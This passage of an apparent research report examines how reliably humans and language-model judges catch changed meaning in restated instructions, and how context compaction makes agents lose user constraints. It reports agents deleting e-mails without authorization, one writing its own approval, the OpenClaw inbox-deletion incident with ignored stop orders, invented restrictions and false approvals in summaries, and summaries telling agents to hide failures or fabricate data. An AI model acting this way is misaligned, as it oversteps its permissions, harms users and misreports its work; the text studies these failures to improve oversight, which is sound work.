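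One likely cause is that readers supply what a rule leaves out. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen, Nelson and Krishnamurthi, 2022) catalogues common misreadings of a related language, linear temporal logic. One is to assume an "always" that isn't there. The rule "if the record is under hold, leave it alone" applies only to the first moment unless the formula includes an "always" operator. A reader who knows what the rule is for may take it to cover the whole job, but an agent that follows the formula could archive a record that was put under hold a minute into the job.

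Training has not solved the problem so far. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, compared people who received no active practice, people who practised, and people who practised and got feedback. Average accuracy was 65 percent, and the three groups did not differ significantly. Practice doesn't explain the improvement on the earlier 45 percent, since the group without it did about as well. Better displays might still help, but the two studies offer little support for that yet, since the first presented specifications in several ways and none made them easy to check.

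A formal version is more precise, but these results show that precision does not automatically make it easier to approve. For most users, concrete cases like TiCoder's are probably a better basis for a decision. The results do not show that people are equally bad at reading English instructions.

### Readers who think everyone agrees with them

Even careful readers may not realize that other people understand the same words differently. In *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (2008), Lawrence Solan, Terri Rosenblatt and Daniel Osherson gave laypeople and judges short cases in which it was debatable whether a contract's wording covered an event. Participants gave their own interpretation and tended to overestimate how many other people would agree with it. Waldon, Brodsky, Ma and Degen found the same bias with a much larger set of insurance cases in *Predicting Consensus in Legal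 Document Interpretation* (2023).

Suppose 60 of 100 employees think "older than seven years" is measured from a record's creation, and 40 think it's measured from the last change. If both groups expect 70 people to agree with them, the first group overestimates by 10 and the second by 30. The people with the less common reading are more mistaken about how common it is, and they have less reason to ask what the phrase means.

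It is therefore more useful to ask several people separately what the agent should do in a specific case, such as a nine-year-old record that someone changed two years ago, than to ask a reviewer whether anyone could understand the restatement differently. Their answers can reveal a disagreement that none of them would have predicted.

### With both texts on the screen

An overseer who can see both texts does not have to remember the approved one, so the choice-blindness figures are poor estimates of how often they would miss a change. The readback figures are poor estimates too, though some controllers have written notes to check against. These studies are more relevant to an overseer who opens both texts but reads only the new one, which is tempting when a plan runs to several pages.

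Expectation can still cause errors when an overseer has both texts, because it doesn't depend on memory. If an agent's last 200 restatements were faithful, its overseer has good reason to expect the next one to be faithful too, and may read it less carefully. Having both texts also doesn't make false consensus less likely. If they contain the same ambiguous phrase, comparing them won't reveal that the agent and the overseer understand it differently. A second text is also little help to someone who can't work out what a formal rule permits.

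The closest evidence on side-by-side comparison comes from Zhang and colleagues' human reviewers, who sometimes disagreed about whether a Lean statement matched the original sentence. Their disagreement shows that the task is hard even for people with relevant training, but not how often they missed a real change. The outside reviewers of the restyled court rules found edits that the drafters had let through, but they were looking for changes and each had only one group of rules to check. Someone approving the tenth plan of the day is unlikely to be as thorough.

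Software that highlights changed words helps when an agent has lightly edited the approved text. But like any check of wording, it helps little with a full paraphrase or a redefined term. The overseer can compare a paraphrase with the approved text part by part, as some judges of formal statements do. This takes longer, but it makes a dropped exception or an added task harder to overlook.

None of these experiments measured how often people miss a change in a long plan when they can see both texts and most plans are faithful. A company could estimate this for its own staff by adapting mutation analysis. It would occasionally show reviewers a restatement with a known change and block the agent from acting on it. If reviewers approved 10 of 50 such restatements, the estimated false approval rate would be 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33 percent. The planted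 changes would have to be rare, or reviewers would begin to expect them and read more carefully than usual.

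## How well do language models notice a changed meaning?

In tests so far, language models have often judged equivalent programs to be different, but have often accepted prose passages whose meaning had changed. Many of these tests used small or old models, so it matters which model produced each result.

### Programs that look different

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EquiBench*, asked 17 models whether the two programs in each of 2,400 pairs were equivalent. Half of the pairs were. The models had to decide without running the code.

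Software generated most of the pairs. For graphics-chip programs, a compiler produced several versions of one calculation, each dividing the work differently. For short machine-code routines, a *superoptimizer* searched for a faster sequence of instructions and proved it equivalent to the original. Other pairs were Python solutions to contest problems, and some of these pairs differed only in variable names.

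The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, judged 78.0 percent of the pairs correctly. Renamed variables caused little trouble, with a top score of 91.5 percent. The hardest categories were the graphics programs, where no model scored above 62.3 percent, and a set of C programs from which a compiler had removed code that had no effect, where the top score was 68.8 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a baseline and only weak evidence of how current models would perform.

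The two kinds of error were far from equal, as the table shows for four of the models.

| Model | Graphics: false rejections | Graphics: false approvals | Machine code: false rejections | Machine code: false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 72.5% | 9.5% | 30.5% | 0.5% |
| o1-mini | 97.5% | 1.0% | 50.0% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.0% | 6.0% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.5% | 7.0% | 56.0% | 5.5% |

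Li and colleagues attribute the false rejections to extensive restructuring, which makes equivalent programs look very different. The low false approval rates for graphics programs are less impressive than they seem, because the non-equivalent pairs came from different calculations and a judge could often reject them without reading closely.

In a smaller but more demanding experiment, the researchers took an equivalent pair of graphics programs that o3-mini had judged correctly and removed, in turn, each of two commands that make parallel threads wait for each other. Without the first command, a thread can read shared data before another has finished writing it. Without the second, a fast thread can overwrite data that a slower one still needs. The model accepted both faulty versions. It rejected them and correctly explained the fault only after the researchers hinted that a synchronization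 command was missing.

Later models have not always shown the same lopsided pattern. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Gheyi and Assunção (2026) tested nine models on human-written solutions to 500 contest problems. When both programs were in the same language, o4-mini judged 16 to 20 percent of equivalent pairs to be different and 7 to 17 percent of non-equivalent pairs to be equivalent, depending on the language. GPT-OSS-20B wrongly rejected 34 to 41 percent of equivalent pairs. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly rejected only 2 percent but accepted at least 93 percent of non-equivalent pairs. On two balanced sets of pairs from *EquiBench*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54 percent, close to chance, because it judged almost every pair equivalent.

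o4-mini wrongly approved more pairs on harder problems. Part of the increase may come from how Sun and colleagues labelled the programs. They counted a solution as incorrect if it failed any of the contest's checks, which include limits on time and memory. A slow program that always gives the right answer would therefore count as different from a fast one, though a judge who compared only outputs could reasonably call the two equivalent.

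### A right verdict for a wrong reason

A correct answer does not show that the judge had a sound argument for it. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) describes a pair of programs that process a row of pixels. For each pixel, both start two numbers, x and y, at 0 and update them repeatedly. The original program resets the numbers after finishing a pixel if another one follows, while the optimized version resets them when it begins the next pixel.

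Claude Opus 5.5 correctly called the programs equivalent, but its explanation included the false claim that x and y match each time the programs return to the top of the outer loop. In one small run, the original has already reset x to 0 between pixels while the optimized version still has x = 5. This difference doesn't affect the result, because the optimized version resets x before using it again. GPT-6.1 Sol also called the programs equivalent, but didn't state how the programs' values are related between the two resets.

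Wang and colleagues therefore asked five models for arguments that a computer could check. The model matches parts of the two programs and states how their variables are related before and after each part, as in side-by-side proofs about loops. A solver checks these claims, and another program checks that they fit together. In its checkable argument, Opus replaced the false step with three cases: before the first pixel, between pixels and after the last.

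The researchers wrote the test's 200 pairs in two invented languages so the models could not rely on familiar code. When the models only had to explain their answers in ordinary prose, each gave the right verdict on at least 66 percent of the pairs. All the pairs were equivalent, so the test can show false rejections but not false approvals of whole programs, and a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100 percent.

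The models differed more on the checkable arguments, of which 36 to 94 percent passed on the first attempt, depending on the model. When the models could see which steps had failed and revise them, the average pass rate rose from 56.4 to 80 percent, and the two strongest models reached 97 percent. The models also checked some of the intermediate claims themselves, and accepted 27 (6.6 percent) of the 411 that the solver refuted. This false approval rate is fairly low, but each claim was short and precisely stated, and a long argument contains many such claims.

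A model may contribute little to an argument that passes, because the format lets it leave a claim unproved for the solver to settle. On the 146 pairs for which GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both ended with accepted arguments, these unproved claims covered about 7 percent of the program statements for Sol and 77 percent for Luna.

### Making the judge produce a counterexample

It is easier to check a claim that two programs differ, because one input is enough to prove it. Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025), in *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, built a training game on this fact:

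1. One model receives a program and writes a changed version, along with an input on which the two behave differently.
2. A computer runs both programs on that input. If they behave the same way, the first model loses.
3. A second model sees both programs but not the input, and has to find one that exposes the difference. It wins if it succeeds.

For example, a program for Fibonacci numbers might return 0 whenever n is 0 or less. The first model changes it to return 0 only when n is exactly 0. The two versions agree on every ordinary input, but for n = −1 the new version keeps calling itself until the computer stops it.

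The researchers trained GPT-4o mini in both roles. On changed versions of programs from the training set, the second model's success rate rose from 76.0 to 87.0 percent. On versions of programs that neither model had seen, it rose from 88.4 to 91.7 percent. In both roles, the two programs are known to differ, so these figures do not measure how well either model would judge an unlabelled pair.

The rule is still useful outside the game. If a judge may reject a rewrite only by naming an input on which the two versions give different outputs, a computer can run both on that input and discard the rejection if the outputs match. This would protect restructured programs like those that the *EquiBench* models rejected. The check works only if both versions can run, and it would not reduce false approvals, since a judge who finds no such input may have missed one.

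Miceli Barone and colleagues also tried a task that resembles redefining a term in an instruction. A line at the top of a short Python program swaps the meanings of two built-in commands, so that `print` measures the length of something and `len` displays it. The model then chooses between two versions of the code below that line. The correct version uses the swapped names, so it looks wrong next to the other, which looks like ordinary Python. GPT-4o mini chose correctly only 1.65 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent. Training on the game raised this to 5.35 percent, but did not help GPT-4.1 nano.

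An earlier version of the study reported a gain for GPT-4.1 nano too. The researchers withdrew it after finding that their checking program sometimes treated equal outputs as different, so some training examples were wrong.

### One changed word in a rewritten passage

Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested whether a judge that catches a changed word will still catch it after someone rewrites the text around it. Each of the 80 short English prose passages received one change to how strong, frequent or exact a claim was. In one, "roughly 1.5 percent water" became "exactly 1.5 percent water". A true value of 1.49 percent could fit the original but would make the new claim false.

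Four models judged each passage in three conditions:

- In the *bare* condition, the planted change was the only difference from the original.
- In the *rewrite* condition, Gemma 4 31B, which was also one of the four judges, had reworded all the other sentences and kept the altered sentence word for word.
- In the *checklist* condition, the judges saw the same rewrites but also received a list of things to check, such as qualifications, negation, frequency and cause.

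In every condition, the judge saw the original beside three candidates. One had the planted change, and the other two were controls. One control only added a heading, so the judge should have accepted it, and the other contradicted the original. The judges accepted 909 of the 924 candidates with an added heading and none of those that contradicted the original.

The table shows how many altered passages each judge wrongly approved, out of those for which it gave a usable answer.

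| Judge | Bare | Rewrite | Rewrite with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 61 of 77 (79%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 (0%) | 18 of 78 (23%) | 0 of 77 (0%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 (16%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 (1%) | 27 of 78 (35%) | 0 of 78 (0%) |

Among passages with a usable answer in both conditions, rewriting raised the false approval rate by 60.0 percentage points for DeepSeek, 35.1 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 23.3 for GLM. Depending on the judge, between 17 and 42 passages passed only after rewriting, and none passed only before it. If rewriting made no difference, a switch in either direction would be equally likely, and even 17 switches would all go in the same direction only about once in 65,000 tries.

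This is probably because the changed word stands out in the bare version, where nothing else has changed. In a typical rewrite, only about a fifth of the surrounding text still matched the original, so the judge had to find one important difference among dozens of harmless ones. For the same reason, o3-mini may have overlooked the missing synchronization command. This may also help explain why a single model call did well on Ahir's short requirements, which left little room to hide a change.

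Heavy rewording therefore seems to push judges towards opposite errors in code and in prose. This may be partly because the judges were asked different questions. The *EquiBench* judges were given a strict definition of equivalence that required them to reject any difference in behaviour. Kaliutau's judges had to decide whether a candidate "preserves the meaning" of the original, which lets a judge ignore a difference it considers small.

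At least one judge, DeepSeek, noticed a change in meaning but still approved the rewrite. The original passage said, "We often mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected a version that only replaced "often" with "always", because the change altered the claim. It approved the full rewrite containing the same altered sentence, though its explanation mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". When given the checklist, it rejected the full rewrite and cited the change in frequency.

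Such cases resemble the air traffic controllers who whispered "close enough", but they seem to be a minority. Only 26 of the 166 explanations for false approvals in the rewrite condition contained both the original word and its replacement. In the others, the judge may have missed the change, or noticed it but not mentioned it in an explanation of fewer than 35 words.

### What the checklist can and cannot fix

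The checklist reduced false approvals for every judge, by 76.0 points for DeepSeek, 54.5 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 24.0 for GLM. Its instructions are to reject any added or dropped claim and any change in certainty, "even if the overall topic and gist match". This both sets a stricter standard and shows the judge where to look. Either could have produced the improvement, but the difference hardly matters to someone who wants fewer false approvals.

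The experiment contained no faithful rewrites, so it is unknown whether the checklist makes judges wrongly reject them. The only candidates that a judge should have accepted were those with an added heading. If the checklist had made judges reject every full rewrite, the results would have looked just as good. GLM accepted 95 percent of the added-heading candidates among the rewrites without the checklist and 90 percent with it, which is a slight sign that the checklist made it stricter.

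The rewrites also changed more than they were supposed to. A review of 24 of them found a possible second change in 20. With the checklist, a judge might have rejected a passage because of one of these extra changes and still missed the planted word. Without the checklist, the extra changes gave the judge more reasons to reject, but approvals still went up, so these changes are unlikely to explain the main effect of rewriting.

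Kaliutau is the study's only author, and one model wrote all the rewrites. The judges were among the smaller models of late 2026, and each answered only once per passage. Only three of the eight planned comparisons met the standards that Kaliutau had set in advance for complete data and reliable controls. The 36 missing answers could not have changed the direction of any of the eight results, so the finding that rewriting hides changes from these judges is fairly secure. The exact percentages apply only to this set of passages, which Kaliutau chose because the changes were clear.

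### How 94 percent agreement can mean very little

Some studies report much better results for model judges. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured how models' test scores change when the questions contain typos or different wording. To show that the altered questions still had the same meaning, three experts and GPT-5 checked questions with typos, missing small words, and words that a program had split or joined. The experts and GPT-5 agreed 94 percent of the time.

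GPT-5 found a loss of crucial information in only five of 2,400 questions, so a judge who approved everything would have agreed with it on the other 2,395. The agreement rate therefore shows that the alterations were mostly harmless, but it does not show that GPT-5 can catch a harmful one.

The 94 percent agreement could even be compatible with a poor detection rate. The experts labelled about 840 questions, so they and GPT-5 differed on about 50. If GPT-5 flagged questions as rarely here as in the full set, it flagged about two of the 840. Nearly all of the disagreements would then be questions that the experts considered damaged and GPT-5 passed.

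The standard was also looser than equivalence, because a question counted as keeping its meaning if its correct answer stayed the same and a reader could still work out that answer. That suits a multiple-choice test, but an instruction to an agent can change in important ways without changing the answer to any one question about it.

GPT-4o judged the paraphrases, which it had also written. It scored each one from 1 to 5, and its score matched the rounded average of three experts' scores 83.3 percent of the time. But about 98 percent of the experts' ratings were 4 or 5. The researchers mixed in a few deliberately bad paraphrases, mainly to check that the experts were using the whole scale. GPT-4o's ranking of the paraphrases agreed only moderately with the experts' ranking, with a correlation of 0.45, where 1 is perfect.

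Kaliutau's and Romanou's results are therefore compatible. A model can match human judgments on nearly all faithful paraphrases and still approve most of the rare paraphrases that change "often" to "always".

### Rewording the judge's own instructions

The main experiments in *Brittlebench* show that models can answer a question differently when its wording changes. Across six multiple-choice tests, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost an average of 5.7 points under the worst type of paraphrase, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 0.4. A judge is also answering a question, so rewording its instructions may change its verdicts on the same texts.

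Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with five models and five wordings of each set of instructions. The tasks included rating answers, summaries and conversations. In one task, which is close to judging a restatement, the model rates from 1 to 5 how far two texts contain the same information. The table shows agreement between repeated judgments on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

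| Judges | Instructions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Models, with almost no randomness | Same wording five times | 0.89 |
| Models, with a common level of randomness | Same wording five times | 0.39 |
| People | Different wordings | 0.80 |
| Models, average over all tasks | Five wordings, almost no randomness | 0.40 |
| Models, comparing the content of two texts | Five wordings, almost no randomness | 0.39 |

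Rewording the instructions had about as much effect as letting the model choose its words with some randomness, which many systems do by default. A single verdict can therefore depend partly on chance even when the instructions stay the same. On the content task, GPT-4o was the most consistent model at 0.54, and Qwen3-VL was the least consistent at 0.23.

Some of the new wordings may have changed the task. For example, a difficult but understandable response would meet the criterion in one version, "understandable", but not the one in another, "clear and easy to comprehend". On average, people rated pairs of instructions 76 out of 100 for requiring the same task. But people who worked from the same reworded instructions still agreed much more than the models did, so changes in the task probably explain only part of the models' disagreement.

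Subasic and colleagues suggest asking the question in several wordings and accepting a score only if more than half of them produce it. On a dataset that compares texts for content and style, this raised the correlation with human scores from 0.44 for the best single wording to 0.63. Some of the gain comes from leaving out items without a majority, which are probably the hardest. Averaging the scores from all five wordings, which keeps every item, gave a correlation of 0.54. The researchers did not test whether repeating one wording five times would work as well.

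A split vote on a restatement is useful because the system can send that case to a person. A unanimous vote is weaker evidence, because five versions of a vague question about meaning could all lead a judge to overlook the same changed word. In Kaliutau's test, it took a stricter question to catch the changed word.

### Ordinary words in insurance contracts

Anyone judging a restatement also needs to know what people normally take a word to cover. The effect of replacing "water" with "liquid", for example, depends on what readers would have counted as water. Some American judges have begun to ask language models questions like this. The federal judge Kevin Newsom asked models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether it included installing an in-ground trampoline.

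In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) compared 15 models with people on 138 insurance cases. The cases came from the study by Waldon and colleagues that had found false consensus among human readers. Each case gives a definition from a policy and describes a loss, and the reader has to say whether the policy covers it. The researchers put each case to the models in nine ways, for example by reversing the order of "yes" and "no" or by asking whether the loss was "not covered".

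Models gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of 15 models and 138 cases. That figure understates how consistent the models would be in normal use, because some of the questions confuse even people, such as whether the reader disagrees that someone is not covered. GPT-4, the strongest model, gave the same verdict under at least eight wordings in 68 of the 138 cases.

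GPT-4 also came closest to people's answers. The researchers used the human answers to choose the best cutoff for its yes-or-no probabilities. With that cutoff and the simplest wording, its verdicts matched the human majority in 83 percent of cases. Always answering "covered" would have matched in 61 percent.

One of GPT-4's errors concerned a sculptor who filled an upstairs bathtub with paint, which leaked when the tub cracked. Her policy covered damage from a sudden "flow of water" from a source inside the house. Only 17 percent of people thought the policy covered the damage, but GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered". A model that reads the policy this way might see little difference if a restatement changed "water" to "liquid", even though most readers would say that the change extends the cover.

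Most of the models in this study had fewer than ten billion parameters, and the researchers deliberately chose ones with little training beyond the basic stages. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026) report in *Speaking of Language* that the latest commercial models' answers depend less on the wording of the question and correlate to some degree with people's answers, but are still sometimes implausible. Schneider also worked on the insurance study.

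### Which results cover the strongest models

Few of these experiments used the strongest models of their time, and fewer still could have revealed both kinds of error.

| Test | Strongest models tested | What the test can show |
|---|---|---|
| *EquiBench* (Li and colleagues) | o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | Both errors in code, but many changed pairs were easy |
| Contest programs (Sun and colleagues) | o4-mini on the full sample | Both errors in code |
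| Equivalence proofs (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 | False rejections, and errors in the argument |
| Planted word changes (Kaliutau) | Four smaller models from late 2026 | False approvals in prose |
| Altered questions (Romanou and colleagues) | GPT-5 as the judge | Very little about false approvals |
| Reworded instructions (Subasic and colleagues) | GPT-4o, Kimi K2.5 | Whether a judge is consistent |
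| Insurance cases (Purushothama and colleagues) | GPT-4 | Agreement with ordinary readers |

Sun and colleagues also tested two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only on cases that o4-mini had repeatedly got wrong, so the results give no overall error rate for either. Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's scores with GPT-4o's, which shows how closely the two models agree but not whether GPT-5.1 is less sensitive to rewording.

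The best evidence on strong models comes from code and mathematics. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 could justify almost all of the equivalences between small programs after feedback, and GPT-6 Astra judged most formalized theorems correctly. In both settings, the two texts or the argument connecting them had a precise form.

The only test on the longer, looser texts that agents produce is small and measures a related skill. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, edited records of agents' work so that they broke the rules of a safety test, then asked models to grade them. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16 violations, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14. Opus also correctly graded 15 of 16 records edited to follow the rules. With so few cases, Opus's true detection rate for violations could be anywhere from about 44 to 86 percent, and the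 differences between the models may be due to chance.

None of these studies measured how often a leading model approves a full paraphrase with one changed commitment. Kaliutau has published the passages and the code, so a company could run the same test on the model it uses. The company should add faithful paraphrases of the same length, because otherwise a judge that rejects every rewrite would get a perfect score.

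## What happens when an AI agent works from its own summary of the instructions?

In most of the tests above, the judge could see both the approved text and the restatement. On a long job, an AI agent often loses the approved text and continues from a summary it wrote itself, sometimes without anyone reading it.

This happens because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*. The user's instructions, the agent's own reasoning and every file or e-mail it opens all take up space there. *Compaction* frees the space by replacing the history with a shorter summary. *Slipstream* (2026), which presents a way to check such summaries, describes compaction as a routine part of long jobs. It works like this:

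1. The software that runs the agent counts the tokens, or short pieces of text, in the window. When the count passes a threshold, the software pauses the agent.
2. A model, usually the one doing the job, writes a summary of the work so far.
3. The software discards the history and puts the summary in its place.
4. The agent resumes. If the user's instructions were in the discarded history, the summary is now the agent's only version of them.

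### Why the goal survives and its conditions do not

The prompt that asks an agent for a summary is mostly about finishing the job. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reprints Anthropic's default wording, which asks the model to write down anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." An exception for records under legal hold fits none of these categories. There is also little room for it, because the summaries in the paper's main tests were on average 182 times shorter than the history they replaced.

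An agent can also recover the goal from its surroundings. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no code derived from the original. A half-finished program on disk shows what the agent is building, but the rules were only in the user's first message. On average, about one of the three was missing from the first summary. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone around six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

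Obeying a prohibition also tends to leave no trace in the log. An agent that has archived 400 records may have 400 log entries about archiving and none about the held records it left alone.

A team that checks only whether the agent completes its task would miss this loss. Salle and colleagues found that the two models with million-token context windows had similar task scores whether compaction was frequent or rare.

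### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her e-mail. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages anyway. She twice told it to stop, in different words, then ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down.

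Yue's explanation is that compaction lost the instruction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that she had first tried the agent on a small test inbox. She called it a "rookie mistake" to then use it on the full one. A small inbox may never fill the context window, so a trial like hers can succeed without testing compaction.

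The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Yue's orders to stop came after the deletions had begun, so the loss of the earlier instruction doesn't explain why the agent ignored those orders. Commenters told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a message containing only the word "stop".

### Repeating the incident in a laboratory

Wang and colleagues gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 e-mails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The inbox exceeded the 100,000-token threshold for compaction, so the agent's context was compacted partway through. The agent then received a message such as "Keep going", which did not authorize any deletion.

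No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted e-mails in 30 of 100 sessions.

| Summary | Sessions | Sessions with a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the instruction to wait | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Lost the instruction to wait | 75 | 28 (37%) |

The 100 sessions came from 20 runs, each of which the researchers continued with five different messages. The "0 of 100" before compaction is therefore 0 of 20, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 percent. In a better comparison, the researchers resumed the same sessions with the instruction repeated in the first new message, and the number with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

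The summary prompt in this experiment had a heading for "Constraints & Preferences", yet only five of the 20 summaries kept the instruction. One summary changed the request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam e-mails, and the agent deleted ten of them.

The 13 remaining sessions show that an agent can have the rule and still break it. One agent wrote its own approval and deleted a message. Another asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, eventually deleting eight messages. Perhaps the repeated instruction had less effect because the summaries still described deletion as the job.

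*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) isolates the effect of the missing rule more clearly. Seven models received a company rule or safety rule, such as a ban on e-mailing people outside the company, and later a request that would break it. With the full history in view, they broke the rule in none of 189 attempts. After compaction, which replaces the history with a summary, they broke it in 30 percent of attempts. For one model, GLM-5.1, Chen edited the summary by hand. The model broke the rule 60 percent of the time when the summary omitted the rule and never when Chen put it back.

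The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. In tests of five company rules, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 7 percent of the time when working from its own summaries, but 53 percent when working from DeepSeek's. Using an agent that follows rules well therefore gives little protection if another model writes its summaries. Compaction raised violations of company rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety rules by only 6. Models often refuse to reveal a customer's social security number even without an instruction, but their training doesn't cover which records a particular company has put on hold.

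### What the 17 percent average includes

Wang and colleagues also inserted 15 kinds of constraint into long chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks. On average, only 17 percent of the constraints survived compaction across eight methods and three settings. Two of the methods shorten the text without having a model write a summary, and these preserved almost nothing. Without them, the average is about 23 percent.

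With one prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98 percent of the constraints in research tasks but 6.7 percent in long chats, so a company that tested its agent only on research would badly misjudge how it handles chats. No method kept more than 28.6 percent of the constraints that people had written themselves in 126 real software requests.

Users can slightly improve the odds that a constraint survives compaction, but not enough to make retention reliable. In tool-using sessions, one method kept 36 percent of the constraints from the first message but 80 percent of those from the last message before compaction. Calling a constraint important also helped, as did repeating it, though repeating it more than about ten times added little.

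### Keeping the rule outside the summary

A direct request to preserve the user's constraints raised retention in long chats from 1.3 to 24.8 percent for one model and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent for another. Storing the constraints separately from the summary worked much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting constraint to a list, which the software attached to the summary after compaction.

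The lists kept between 90 and 95 percent of the constraints, depending on the setting. To test behaviour, the researchers asked a model to choose between a response that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it. The model chose correctly about 54 percent of the time when given the summary alone and 93 to 96 percent of the time when given the list.

This result probably overstates how well the method works. The inserted constraints began with "For the rest of this session", which made them easy to spot for a model told to find lasting instructions. People usually give less obvious signals. The model also rewrites each constraint as one sentence, so its list is another restatement that somebody has to judge.

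Copying the approved words avoids that problem. In Chen's version, the software puts the original rule back after every compaction, which takes about 47 tokens, and the models again broke no rules in 189 attempts. Repeating an instruction may have been less effective for the inbox agents because they kept working for many turns, while Chen's models faced a single request soon after compaction.

The effect of compaction also depends on where the software stores the rule. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the software left intact. It caused many more when the same rule arrived as a user's instruction or as a "memory" entry in the conversation. OpenClaw's separate memory file does survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware, and the agent added Yue's instruction to it after the incident.

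An exact copy of the approved sentence can still be incomplete. If the company defined "legal hold" in a separate message, the definition has to go on the list too. Otherwise the agent may supply its own meaning for the term.

### Losses over several rounds

Long jobs can involve many compactions. The GPT models averaged between 15 and 28 per run at the lowest threshold Salle and colleagues tested.

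Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, put 20 project constraints into a simulated conversation of 88 turns and compacted it three times. The constraints were arbitrary choices, such as allowing seven retries instead of the usual three. The table compares the results with what would happen if each compaction kept 91 percent of the remaining constraints.

| Round | Total compression | Constraints kept | Expected at a constant 91% | Share of the previous round's constraints kept |
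|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 times | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 17 times | 62% | 83% | 68% |
| 3 | 31 times | 46% | 75% | 74% |

The second compaction only about halved the text, yet it removed almost a third of the remaining constraints, so extrapolating from the first would have greatly underestimated the loss. This is probably because the first summary had already removed small talk and repetition, leaving a dense text to cut. The model's output didn't indicate that anything was missing, and it violated the lost constraints.

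These figures are averages over five runs of one artificial conversation. Losses don't always speed up. In the program-rebuilding task, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. That left about a third of the rules, whereas less than 2 percent would have remained if each round had removed a third of what was left. Some models lose many more rules than others, and a rule that is in one short summary may be easier to carry into the next. No single loss rate fits both tests, so a team has to measure its own agent over as many rounds as a real job takes.

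### Summaries that add rules

A summary can also contain permissions or restrictions that nobody gave. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) gave two small models office and coding tasks with an exact record of which actions the agent could take, then compared the models' summaries with that record.

| Error in the summary | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction that nobody imposed | 1.2% | 2.4% |
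| Approval that did not exist or no longer applied | 0.1% | 1.3% |

The true rates could be higher. Two AI readers checked only the summaries that a program had flagged, and human readers who checked a sample found more errors than the AI readers did.

Many of the invented restrictions began with a real refusal. In one case, the system refused an agent's request to publish to the wrong place. The agent then wrote in its summary that publishing the release notes needed "explicit approval", although no such approval was needed. The false approvals often came from a withdrawn approval or from a remark by someone with no authority to approve anything.

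False approvals are rarer than invented restrictions but more dangerous, because they loosen the instructions. Chu reran the agents from the moment of compaction, with the false sentence either left in or replaced by harmless filler. Across two sets of tests, replacing a false approval reduced the runs with unauthorized actions from 24 of 120 to 7 of 120. Chu decided to combine the two sets after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 of 48 to 11 of 48. Replacing invented restrictions had no reliable effect on how often agents asked for needless confirmation.

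Attaching the correct permissions to a summary does not always stop an agent from acting on a false one. When Chu planted a false approval in the summary, agents took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. Adding the true permissions reduced this only to 42, while removing the false sentence reduced it to 1. A judge therefore has to check the summary for claims that contradict the exact rules, even when those rules are attached.

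Changing one sentence in the agents' standing instructions prevented many invented restrictions. Chu replaced the vague "Some actions need approval" with a sentence stating that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8 to 0.3 percent, and agents still asked for the approvals they needed. The new sentence is safe only if the rules and the request together name every action that needs approval.

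The models in the main tests are small, but Chu cites OpenAI reports, updated in September 2026, of similar behaviour during training. In one case, an agent followed task restrictions it had invented before compaction. OpenAI also found instructions to hide failures or make up missing data in 2.15 percent of one model's summaries and 0.27 percent of another's. It reported that better grading lowered the rate in later training.

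### When the user changes the instructions

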